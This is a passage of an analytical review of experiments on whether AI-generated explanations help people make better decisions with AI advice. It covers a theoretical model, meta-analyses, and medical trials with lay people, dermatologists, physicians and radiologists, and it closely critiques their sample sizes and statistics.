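People leave information unused partly because examining a case takes effort. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt model a person who draws the right conclusions from what they know, but for whom paying attention takes effort. A machine advises this person on a yes-or-no decision. The machine is either good, meaning it is always right, or bad, meaning its advice is no better than a coin toss. The person knows how likely the machine is to be good, but not whether it is.

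In this model, an explanation is a clue to the machine's quality. Its precision ranges from 50% (useless) to 100% (conclusive). After seeing the advice and the explanation, the person can examine the case, which takes more effort the more uncertainty they remove. They stop when greater certainty is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose both answers are equally common, the machine has an even chance of being good, and the person stops examining a case once they are 90% sure. The advice is right 75% of the time, so a person who has only the advice is 75% sure of it. They then examine the case until they are 90% sure of either answer, and are right 90% of the time.

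A favourable explanation with a precision of 70% makes the person 85% sure of the advice, and an unfavourable one makes them 65% sure. Neither is enough for them to rely on the advice alone, so they still examine every case and remain 90% accurate. The explanation only reduces their effort, by about 11%.

With a precision of 90%, a favourable explanation makes the person 95% sure of the advice, and they follow it without examining the case. An unfavourable one leaves them 55% sure, so they examine the case. Each kind of explanation occurs half the time, and overall accuracy is 92.5%. The person follows wrong advice in 5.3% of all decisions, down from 8.1%, but rejects correct advice in 2.2%, up from 1.9%, because some unfavourable explanations come with correct advice.

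Boyacı and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. Explanations below a certain precision save effort without changing accuracy or the rate of either kind of error. Once explanations are more precise than that, they raise accuracy and reduce overreliance, but they also increase underreliance. The effects are larger when the person has less capacity for attention, the task is complex or the stakes are low. When attention takes little effort or the stakes are high, the person examines the case closely even without an explanation.

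*Beyond the Black Box* finds that more precise explanations can also add to the workload when someone is short of time, faces a complex task and doubts the machine. Suppose this person stops work once they are 70% sure, and thinks the machine has only a 30% chance of being good. The advice alone makes them 65% sure, so they have little left to do. A conclusive explanation will usually reveal that the machine is bad, which puts them back to 50%. In the model, the explanation raises their accuracy from 70% to 79%, which makes it worth having, but it also raises their average effort by more than half, so it is a poor way to save time in a busy clinic.

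These results depend on the assumption that the person judges the clue correctly. That assumption rules out explanations that persuade people to trust a bad machine, because better information can't make someone who reasons this well less accurate on average. It also implies that random highlighting would have no effect. The model includes only explanations about the machine, so it leaves out what a doctor can learn by comparing an explanation that mentions a ragged border with the mole itself.

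## Experiments comparing AI advice with and without explanations

Boyacı and colleagues assume that people give an explanation exactly the weight it deserves. To see how people actually use explanations, researchers have to compare the decisions people make when given the same advice on the same cases, with and without an explanation.

Keeping a language model's advice the same across explanations takes care, because asking for a different explanation can change the model's answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict the incomes of 58 people and explain its predictions, using three prompts that differed only in the style of explanation they requested. Two of the 58 predictions changed with the prompt, as did three of another 58 about whether students would pass a course. The researchers left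 those cases out of their experiment so that people who saw different explanations would still see the same advice.

### Early results and proxy tasks

Alufaisan and colleagues (2020) found no significant benefit from adding explanations to AI advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, pointed out that in earlier experiments that had found a benefit, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so people could improve simply by following it more often. Bansal and colleagues used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants, who judged whether reviews were positive or answered LSAT questions. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

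Many researchers had evaluated explanations without testing them on decisions. Some used a proxy task, such as asking people to predict the AI's output from its explanation. Others asked people how much they trusted the system or which explanations they preferred. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared these methods with real decisions and found that neither proxy-task results nor people's ratings predicted results on the decisions. The apartment-price experiments support the finding about proxy tasks, since the participants who were best at predicting the model were no better at using it.

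Ratings are not always misleading, though. In two of the three experiments in *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the kind of help that people rated clearest also led to the most accurate decisions. In the other experiment, people became more confident after an explanation but not more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues still conclude from the three experiments that confidence, trust and perceived clarity are poor predictors of how well people decide with AI.

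Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines "utility" as whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, and distinguishes this from faithfulness and plausibility. Few researchers have measured utility. According to *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report from Bug.hr, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 mentioned any evaluation by people, and only 126, or 0.7%, supported their claims with tests on people. The researchers had expected 30–40%.

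### Pooled results

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations had no additional effect over predictions alone.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People did better with AI than without it, but on average people with AI did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), and explanations from the AI made no significant difference to its size.

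That last result is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem, because Vaccaro and colleagues were partly comparing different experiments. An experiment with explanations may also have had a harder task or a less accurate AI than one without. The average effect can also be near zero when explanations help on some tasks and do harm on others, as in the ten comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues list. Both meta-analyses draw mostly on experiments from before language models could write fluent explanations, which people may find far more convincing than a list of feature weights.

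### Written explanations that did not help

The experiment by Marusich and colleagues largely repeats the one by Alufaisan and colleagues, with several of the same researchers and one of the same tasks. They divided 320 people into eight groups of 40. Four groups predicted incomes from census data, and four predicted whether students would pass a course. For each task, one group saw only GPT-4o's predictions. The other three also saw explanations, which were neutral for one group, mildly persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

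The researchers expected persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but they found no significant difference in accuracy among the four conditions (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw none (p = 0.03). Extremely persuasive explanations seem to have had less of this effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

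GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time on these tasks, so following all of its advice more often should have raised accuracy slightly. But in an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. In another exploratory analysis, they found that about 30% of people did better than the AI when they saw predictions alone or with neutral explanations, compared with 23% when they saw persuasive explanations, but this difference was not significant.

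The experiment could have missed a small benefit. With 80 people in each condition and 20 cases per person, a rough calculation suggests that it could reliably detect only differences of at least 4 or 5 percentage points. If explanations made people follow 5% more of the advice, whether right or wrong, and the AI were right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by only 2 points according to the formula.

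Cohen and colleagues tested explanations on visual puzzles. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and the solver works out the rule and picks the missing pattern from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

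Accuracy fell only slightly, from 103 correct answers before the explanation to 100 after it, based on the percentages reported for the 206 trials in which the researchers could compare all the answers. This is too little data to rule out a useful benefit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they did no power analysis beforehand, and they advise caution about results that show no effect. In their abstract, they claim more boldly that fluent explanations "systematically" increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy.

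The design may also have made the explanations less effective. Participants had already answered the puzzle twice before they saw an explanation, and they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. People who see the AI's answer and explanation together haven't yet committed to an answer.

In the next experiment, separate groups of 20 people attempted ten puzzles each, with different kinds of help. People with no AI were right 24.6% of the time. Accuracy was 53.5% with the AI's answer, 57.0% with the answer and a written explanation, and 55.0% with the answer and a heat map. But the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group, so that the AI was right on six of the ten each time, and the AI also differed between groups. The written explanations came with answers from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the heat maps came with answers from a network trained on such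 puzzles, and people who saw only answers got half from each. The 3.5-point gain with written explanations could therefore be due to easier puzzles or to AI mistakes that were easier to spot. With 20 people per group, it could also be chance.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports one of the larger experiments, which took place in a real competition. MIT Solve runs annual contests for projects that tackle social problems, and in 2024 it invited proposals on access to health care. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community members screened 48 of these proposals to decide which should go on to the next round. Sometimes they worked alone, sometimes they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and sometimes they saw the recommendation with written reasons.

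Lane and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions and reported that people screened better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with written reasons. The reasons made people follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the study, in which bare recommendations improve the quality of decisions "whereas narrative explanations do not". In both versions, adding reasons to the recommendations brought no further improvement, but the newer one gives less support to the claim that people with explained advice do better than people with no advice.

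According to Wright, screeners were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject a proposal when these came with reasons. They therefore turned down more proposals that an independent panel of experts thought should have gone through, and the written reasons did not bring them closer to the experts' judgments. The experts may have been wrong about some of the proposals, since their judgment is a less certain standard of correctness than a biopsy result or the answer to a logic question. Lane and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell how good an idea was even after someone has tried it.

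### Explanations that helped

Senoner and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested heat maps on people doing their own jobs. Workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgments about whether products had defects, and radiologists made 5,650 judgments about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. Everyone received advice from an AI, and some also saw a heat map of the areas that most influenced the advice. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). The researchers preregistered both experiments. These are among the best results for explanations. They come from experienced workers, whereas many experiments that found no benefit used members of the public.

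The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a smaller benefit from explanations. GPT-5.1 judged whether each asking price was reasonable, and three car experts decided the right answers. The odds of a correct decision were 16% higher when people saw explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 33%. Accuracy was 62.5% without explanations and 65.4% with them. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.025) because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. The confidence interval is two-sided, and its lower end is at no effect.

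Most of the gain came from people following correct advice more often, so its size depended on how accurate the AI was. If the AI had been right 50% of the time instead of 75%, the same changes in behaviour would have added 1.2 points instead of 3.

The largest gain was in the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where 80 people answered LSAT questions. Accuracy was 24 points higher when people saw a language model's explanations than when they saw only its answers. The results match those in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. With explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers, compared with 62.5% without them. When the model was wrong, people found the correct answer 47.5% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without. Increased trust cannot account for the gain, because the model was right on only 60% of the questions and people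 with explanations did better than that.

Each group had only 20 people and answered the same ten questions, so the true effect could be much smaller. The explanations by human experts, which Cohen and colleagues took from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, were associated with a gain of only 7 points.

### Explanations alongside the evidence

People can check an answer more directly if they have the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw the model's certainty score and could open the two documents it had used. One group also got an explanation of the verdict. Another got an explanation of the model's certainty, which might mention that the documents contradicted each other. A control group got a restatement of the verdict and certainty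 score instead of an explanation.

In trial runs, the researchers had asked participants only whether each claim was true. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, since they could answer without it. The researchers then set a five-minute limit and instead asked participants to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. This made the advice relevant again, but the trial runs suggest that people with good evidence and enough time may not need AI advice, whether or not it comes with an explanation.

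In the main experiment, participants considered the documents the most useful information, with or without an explanation and whether the AI was right or wrong. Those with explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the AI more and the documents if they trusted it less.

So explanations may partly replace checking the documents. That saves time if the AI is right, but it could lead people to accept a mistake they would have found by checking. The experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions, because every group had them. The finding that the documents were useful also rests partly on participants' opinions, which Buçinca and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide to performance.

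Making the documents easy to open probably mattered. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, even though they opened a source only 22–28% of the time. Those sources were all high-quality, but a list of impressive, irrelevant sources might reassure people just as much.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how much explanations changed accuracy compared with the AI's advice alone.

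| Experiment | Explanation | Same advice with and without it? | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues, incomes and course results | Written, in three styles | Yes | No significant change |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles, answers revised in stages | Written or heat map | Yes | −1.0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles, separate groups | Written | No | +3.5 |
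| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | Written | Yes | +24.0 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used cars | Written | Yes | +2.9 |
| Lane and colleagues, MIT Solve proposals | Written | Yes | No improvement |
| Senoner and colleagues, factory products | Heat map | Yes | +7.7 |
| Senoner and colleagues, chest X-rays | Heat map | Yes | +4.7 |

Differences in the advice can't explain this pattern, because results vary widely even among the experiments that kept the advice the same. Small samples explain some of the variation. The used-car experiment could reliably detect gains of 3.7 points or more, and it found a smaller gain. A true benefit of about 2 points would be compatible both with that finding and with the lack of a significant effect in the experiment on predicting incomes and course results, so the two results may be consistent.

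The difference in accuracy between the AI and the person also matters, but it doesn't predict the results very well. When the AI is much more accurate, people have more to gain from trusting it more, as in the used-car experiment. On the visual puzzles, the AI was right 60% of the time and people alone only 24.6%, yet adding explanations to the AI's answers helped little or not at all. The difference also can't explain how people with explanations beat the AI on the LSAT questions.

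Several of the results fit Fok and Weld's focus on whether people can use an explanation to check the AI's answer. Nobody can confirm from a written explanation that a student will pass a course, but a heat map of a factory product shows a worker where to look for a scratch. Fok and Weld class heat maps as unverifiable, which may be right for a task like diagnosing a mole, where the doctor can already see the whole spot and has to interpret it. When the task is to find a small defect, much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. Once a heat map marks a spot, the worker can see at once whether the defect is real, although checking that a product has no defects still means searching all of it.

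In the experiment on proposals at MIT Solve, GPT-4 could recommend rejecting a proposal for failing an objective criterion, which concerned facts, or a subjective one, which called for an opinion. In the early analysis by Lane and colleagues, written explanations made no difference to how often people followed the objective recommendations, but made people 12 percentage points more likely to follow the subjective ones, where there was less to check. People who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for rejection also overruled it more often, especially when it provided written explanations. Examining the reasons may have exposed mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have looked for grounds to overrule it.

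The effort of checking an explanation may also matter. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos described to Stanford HAI, going through an AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the reading task, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. Written explanations of visual puzzles may have the same drawback. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people had to translate the sentences back into shapes and positions, whereas LSAT questions and their explanations are both text. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support this idea, since a line through the maze helped people but written directions to the same exit did not.

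But the puzzle and LSAT experiments also differed in other ways. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to choose the best answer and explain its logic in three or four lines. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option and say how it related to the argument. Comments on every option help people compare them and give them reasons to doubt the AI's choice, while an argument for one option mostly gives them reasons to agree. The gain on the LSAT questions might therefore come from the verbal task, the better model or the comments on the other options. Researchers could test the effect of those comments by giving people the same puzzles and AI answers, with comments on either one option or all eight.

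## Doctors and lay people: the medical evidence

Many of those experiments used members of the public, who know little about the task beyond what the researchers tell them. Doctors know much more, and two trials from 2026 that tested whether written explanations help them seem to conflict. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), primary care physicians improved most when they saw the AI's diagnosis without reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists did best with step-by-step reasons.

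### Lay people with written reasons

Xu and colleagues first taught their 623 lay participants a checklist of warning signs for melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 photographs, ten of which the classifier had labelled correctly, with and without AI help. The AI help always included the classifier's label and confidence score. One group saw nothing else, while the others also got a heat map, three similar photographs or GPT-4V's written reasons. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging without AI.

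| Help | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that raised accuracy most when the classifier was right also lowered it most when the classifier was wrong. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, a change in accuracy was also a change in how often people followed the label. Compared with the label alone, written reasons made people follow right labels about 4.8 points more often and wrong labels about 6.5 points more often. Their discernment between right and wrong labels therefore fell slightly, and their overall accuracy rose only because most of the labels were right.

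The same figures give a rough idea of how accurate a classifier must be before written reasons pay off. If its accuracy is a, the change in a lay person's accuracy is

13.4a − 21.1(1 − a) with written reasons, and

8.6a − 14.6(1 − a) with the label alone.

These are equal when 4.8a = 6.5(1 − a), which gives a ≈ 57.5%. (This is calculated from Xu and colleagues' figures; they don't report a break-even point.) Written reasons raise average accuracy compared with the label alone when a is above 57.5%, and lower it when a is below 57.5%.

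At 57.5%, though, people would do better with no AI, because either kind of help would lower their accuracy by about 1.3 points. The label alone improves on unaided judgment only when the classifier is at least about 63% accurate, and the label with reasons only when it is at least about 61% accurate. Xu and colleagues fairly call the explanations a "double-edged sword", but on these figures, if a classifier is accurate enough to be worth showing to lay people, adding written reasons will probably raise their average accuracy further.

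Written reasons can still do harm in some cases that an average hides. For the unusual melanoma in the earlier example, which a classifier gets right only 40% of the time, they would leave lay people about 2 points less accurate than the label alone. The gains also came mostly from fewer false alarms. Over all four kinds of help, accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points, which implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanomas.

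The break-even point is also very uncertain. After adjusting for age, gender and other factors, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss from written reasons at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Across that interval alone, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 6% to 66%. People might also follow a classifier less readily if they noticed that it was often wrong.

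The lay participants weren't very sensitive to the quality of explanations, so better explanations might not solve the problem. When the classifier was right, written reasons that dermatologists had rated as poor improved accuracy by 11.7 points more than poor heat maps did, and by 9.2 points more than poorly matched photographs. GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. More often, it cited signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. It was told to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made it sound more confident. The instructions also left no room for reasons against the diagnosis, so explanations that mention doubts might have a different effect.

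All these figures come from the 2025 preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published paper by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same gain of about 13% and loss of about 21% for lay people given written reasons.

### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw only a photograph, without the patient's history or an examination, and typed in as many as three possible diagnoses. Most photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma, but 30 others could also appear. Without AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The label and confidence score raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and written reasons raised it by 17.7.

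In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reported for MIT News that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction", and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* repeated the claim. This is true of the sample averages, but the 8.1-point drop with written reasons was not significant (p = 0.268), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better.

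Wrong labels hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them, but this is little evidence for a second claim, that physicians, unlike lay people, resisted wrong advice. These physicians were so seldom right on their own that wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who copies a wrong diagnosis from the classifier scores zero, and so does one who insists on a different wrong diagnosis. Much of any overreliance by the physicians would therefore not show up in their accuracy. It does show up in the lay people's accuracy, because they chose between only melanoma and nevus and so were right whenever they rejected a wrong label.

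The physicians' larger problem was underreliance. The classifier was right about 80% of the time. With its help, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their three about 60% of the time but ranked it first only about 33% of the time. Had they copied the classifier, they would have ranked the right diagnosis first more than twice as often. Some of their apparent resistance to bad advice may be reluctance to follow advice in general.

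Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, a fairer comparison than the one with lay people. A participant counted as deferential if they were right only when the classifier was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This is some evidence that training protects people from deference, but the measure has the same weakness. Each person saw only two or three wrong labels, and a student who rejected all of them but then guessed wrong would still count as deferential, so the difference may arise because the physicians knew more dermatology.

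The written reasons did appear to help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). That could matter because a doctor who knows when they are likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist. When the classifier was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with written reasons than with the other kinds of help. But the reported p-value for the 0.49 correlation implies a sample of only about 26 physicians.

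### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, making 2,020 assessments. Each case consisted of one or two scans and a few sentences about the patient, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis.

A control group of radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The "standard output" gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The "differential diagnosis" listed five possible diagnoses and briefly justified each. The third format was a chain-of-thought explanation of a single diagnosis.

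Radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001) and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the standard output (p = 0.040). The second comparison is the one relevant to explanations, and its groups had only 23 and 24 radiologists.

The experiment is also partly a test of short reasons against long ones, because the standard outputs could include reasons too. In one case, a woman had a tumour behind an eye that had been blind for years, along with masses in her liver. The standard output mentioned the eye, the liver and her history, and concluded that a cancer had probably spread from the eye. The standard outputs averaged 63 words and the chain-of-thought explanations 189.

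The advice also differed. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 15 with the standard prompt. One case in 20 is worth 5 points of accuracy. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, so this one case could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points, if nobody would have solved it with the wrong advice. Marusich and colleagues dropped such cases from their experiment. Spitzer and colleagues kept them on purpose, because a hospital that changes its prompt will also change the advice. Keeping them makes sense for choosing a prompt, but it makes the effect of the explanation harder to isolate.

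They did try to separate the two, with several further analyses.

| Analysis | Advantage of chain-of-thought over standard output |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.2 points (p = 0.040) |
| Adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills | 7.0 points (p = 0.081) |
| Adjusted for decision time and the length of advice and answers | 2.5 points (no p-value given) |
| Adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right | Odds of a correct diagnosis about 66% higher (p = 0.016) |
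| Only cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong | 4.4 points (not significant) |

Every estimate favours the chain-of-thought explanations, but some are more reliable than others. Spitzer and colleagues give the figures in the second row for both this comparison and one with the control group, so one of the two may be a mistake. The adjustment for time and length is probably too severe, since step-by-step explanations have to be longer and take time to read. Adjusting for whether GPT-4 was right addresses the main problem, and the advantage remains. The last analysis is the cleanest, but the percentages suggest that it used only eight of the 20 cases. Most radiologists solved those cases without help, so there was little room for improvement. A benefit seems likely, though it may well be smaller than 7 points.

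Spitzer and colleagues think the radiologists benefited because step-by-step reasons let them spot GPT-4's errors. Their own figures give little support to this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with chain-of-thought explanations and 30.6% of the time with the standard output. The clearest difference came when GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for faulty reasons. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of those diagnoses with chain-of-thought explanations and 81.2% with the standard output. So the longer explanations may have helped mainly by making right answers more convincing, even when the reasoning was flawed. (The cases in each category differed between formats, so this comparison is rough.)

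The differential diagnosis was the longest format, at 209 words, but radiologists who saw it did no better than the standard-output group. They followed its first diagnosis 80.0% of the time when that diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong. This counts against the idea that the LSAT explanations worked because they discussed every option. The results may differ because the right answer to an LSAT question is always among the options, whereas GPT-4's five diagnoses omitted the right one in four of the 20 cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named diagnoses may discourage doctors from thinking of others.

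The two trials conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for written reasons compared with a bare label runs from −20.7 to +4.4 points among the primary care physicians. For chain-of-thought explanations compared with the standard output, it runs from +0.3 to +14.2 points among the radiologists. A true benefit of 2 or 3 points would fit both intervals. The true effects may still differ, because only the radiologists were working in their own specialty. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 made its own diagnoses in the radiology trial, while GPT-4V justified a diagnosis from another program in the skin experiment.

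### Dermatologists and their own vocabulary

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, is a better test of explanations for specialists, because the same doctors judged the same images with the AI's advice alone and with an explanation added. The researchers trained the classifier on dermatologists' explanations, so it named features that dermatologists look for and marked where it found them. It showed only its highest-confidence explanation.

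The gain of 2.8 points was significant (p = 0.013), but it is less than half an image out of 16. Every dermatologist saw the plain advice first and the explained advice later, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same mole twice. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but concede that the dermatologists may have been more attentive in one phase than in the other. Reversing the order for half of the dermatologists would have dealt with both problems.

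In the earlier experiment with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased confidence and trust but did not significantly increase accuracy. That system listed every feature it detected, including those it was unsure of. Chanda and colleagues suspect this was too much information. That is plausible, but the later experiment also used a more accurate classifier and asked the doctors fewer other questions.

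The eye tracking adds a little evidence about checking. Dermatologists looked harder at cases where they disagreed with the classifier, whether or not they saw explanations. With plain advice, their eyes paused on an average of 14.2 spots when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7.

### A biased model that doctors failed to catch

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether explanations protect doctors from bad advice. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a model rated how likely each was. According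 to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations. The explanations were heat maps of the patient's chest X-ray.

The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. Jabbour and colleagues also trained some models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density instead of the lungs. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps. With heat maps, they still lowered it by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

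This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors are generally resilient. Unlike the physicians in the skin experiment, these clinicians were usually right on their own, so bad advice could lower their accuracy substantially, and it did. They surely knew that thin bones are no sign of pneumonia. But a heat map shows only which part of the X-ray influenced the model, and the doctor has to work out why. To catch the bias, they had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that it indicated the patient's age and infer that the model was relying on age. A written explanation such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to reject.

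A small survey offers similar evidence. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation. Although 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnoses, half trusted false diagnoses across all the kinds of explanation.

Reviews of the wider medical literature find no consistent benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions,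 and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that AI advice and heat maps did little to improve the diagnosis of genetic conditions from photographs of faces. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every kind of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

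### What expertise changes

Xu attributes the difference between lay people and doctors to how they use an explanation. An expert can compare it with what they already know. For someone with less experience, Xu told Columbia DBMI, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

The lay participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, and they could see in the photograph that the benign mole was asymmetrical. In a sense they checked the reason, and it was true. But they didn't know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical too. A dermatologist has seen many of them, so the same asymmetry is much weaker evidence to a dermatologist than to a lay person. Expertise here means knowing how much a reason should count, not just being able to confirm it, and this is one of Fok and Weld's conditions for checking an answer.

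That would also explain why specialists with more years of practice don't seem to benefit more from explanations. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists' experience did not correlate with how much they gained from explanations (−0.08, p = 0.55). Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar results for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in radiology. In the earlier melanoma experiment, however, clinicians who worked more with dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained more from explanations. Those explanations concerned features that doctors see through the magnifier, so familiarity with it may have mattered more than seniority.

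General knowledge about AI doesn't appear to be a substitute. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which training in AI literacy did not stop people from trusting a language model too much when making diagnoses. Medical knowledge doesn't fully protect people either, because even the physicians in the skin experiment deferred more to the classifier when they saw its advice before making their own diagnosis.

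This account of expertise fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it properly. Xu and colleagues gave lay people and physicians different tasks, which may account for part of the difference between the groups. In a better experiment, lay people, primary care physicians and dermatologists would see the same moles, labels and reasons, and say how strongly each reason supports the diagnosis before they decide. Until then, a hospital that finds written reasons safe for its dermatologists shouldn't assume they are safe for patients who read them at home.

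## How explanations are ignored, persuade wrongly or misstate the reasons

An explanation can help doctors or patients only if they read it. In most experiments it appears on the screen automatically, but at work people can often leave it unopened.

### Declining to look

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people look at explanations when they have the choice. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people took part online as loan officers for a private American lender. They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers seeking real $10,000 loans. In each pair, an AI had put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and favour the safer borrower, or override it and treat the two alike. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about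 80% chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

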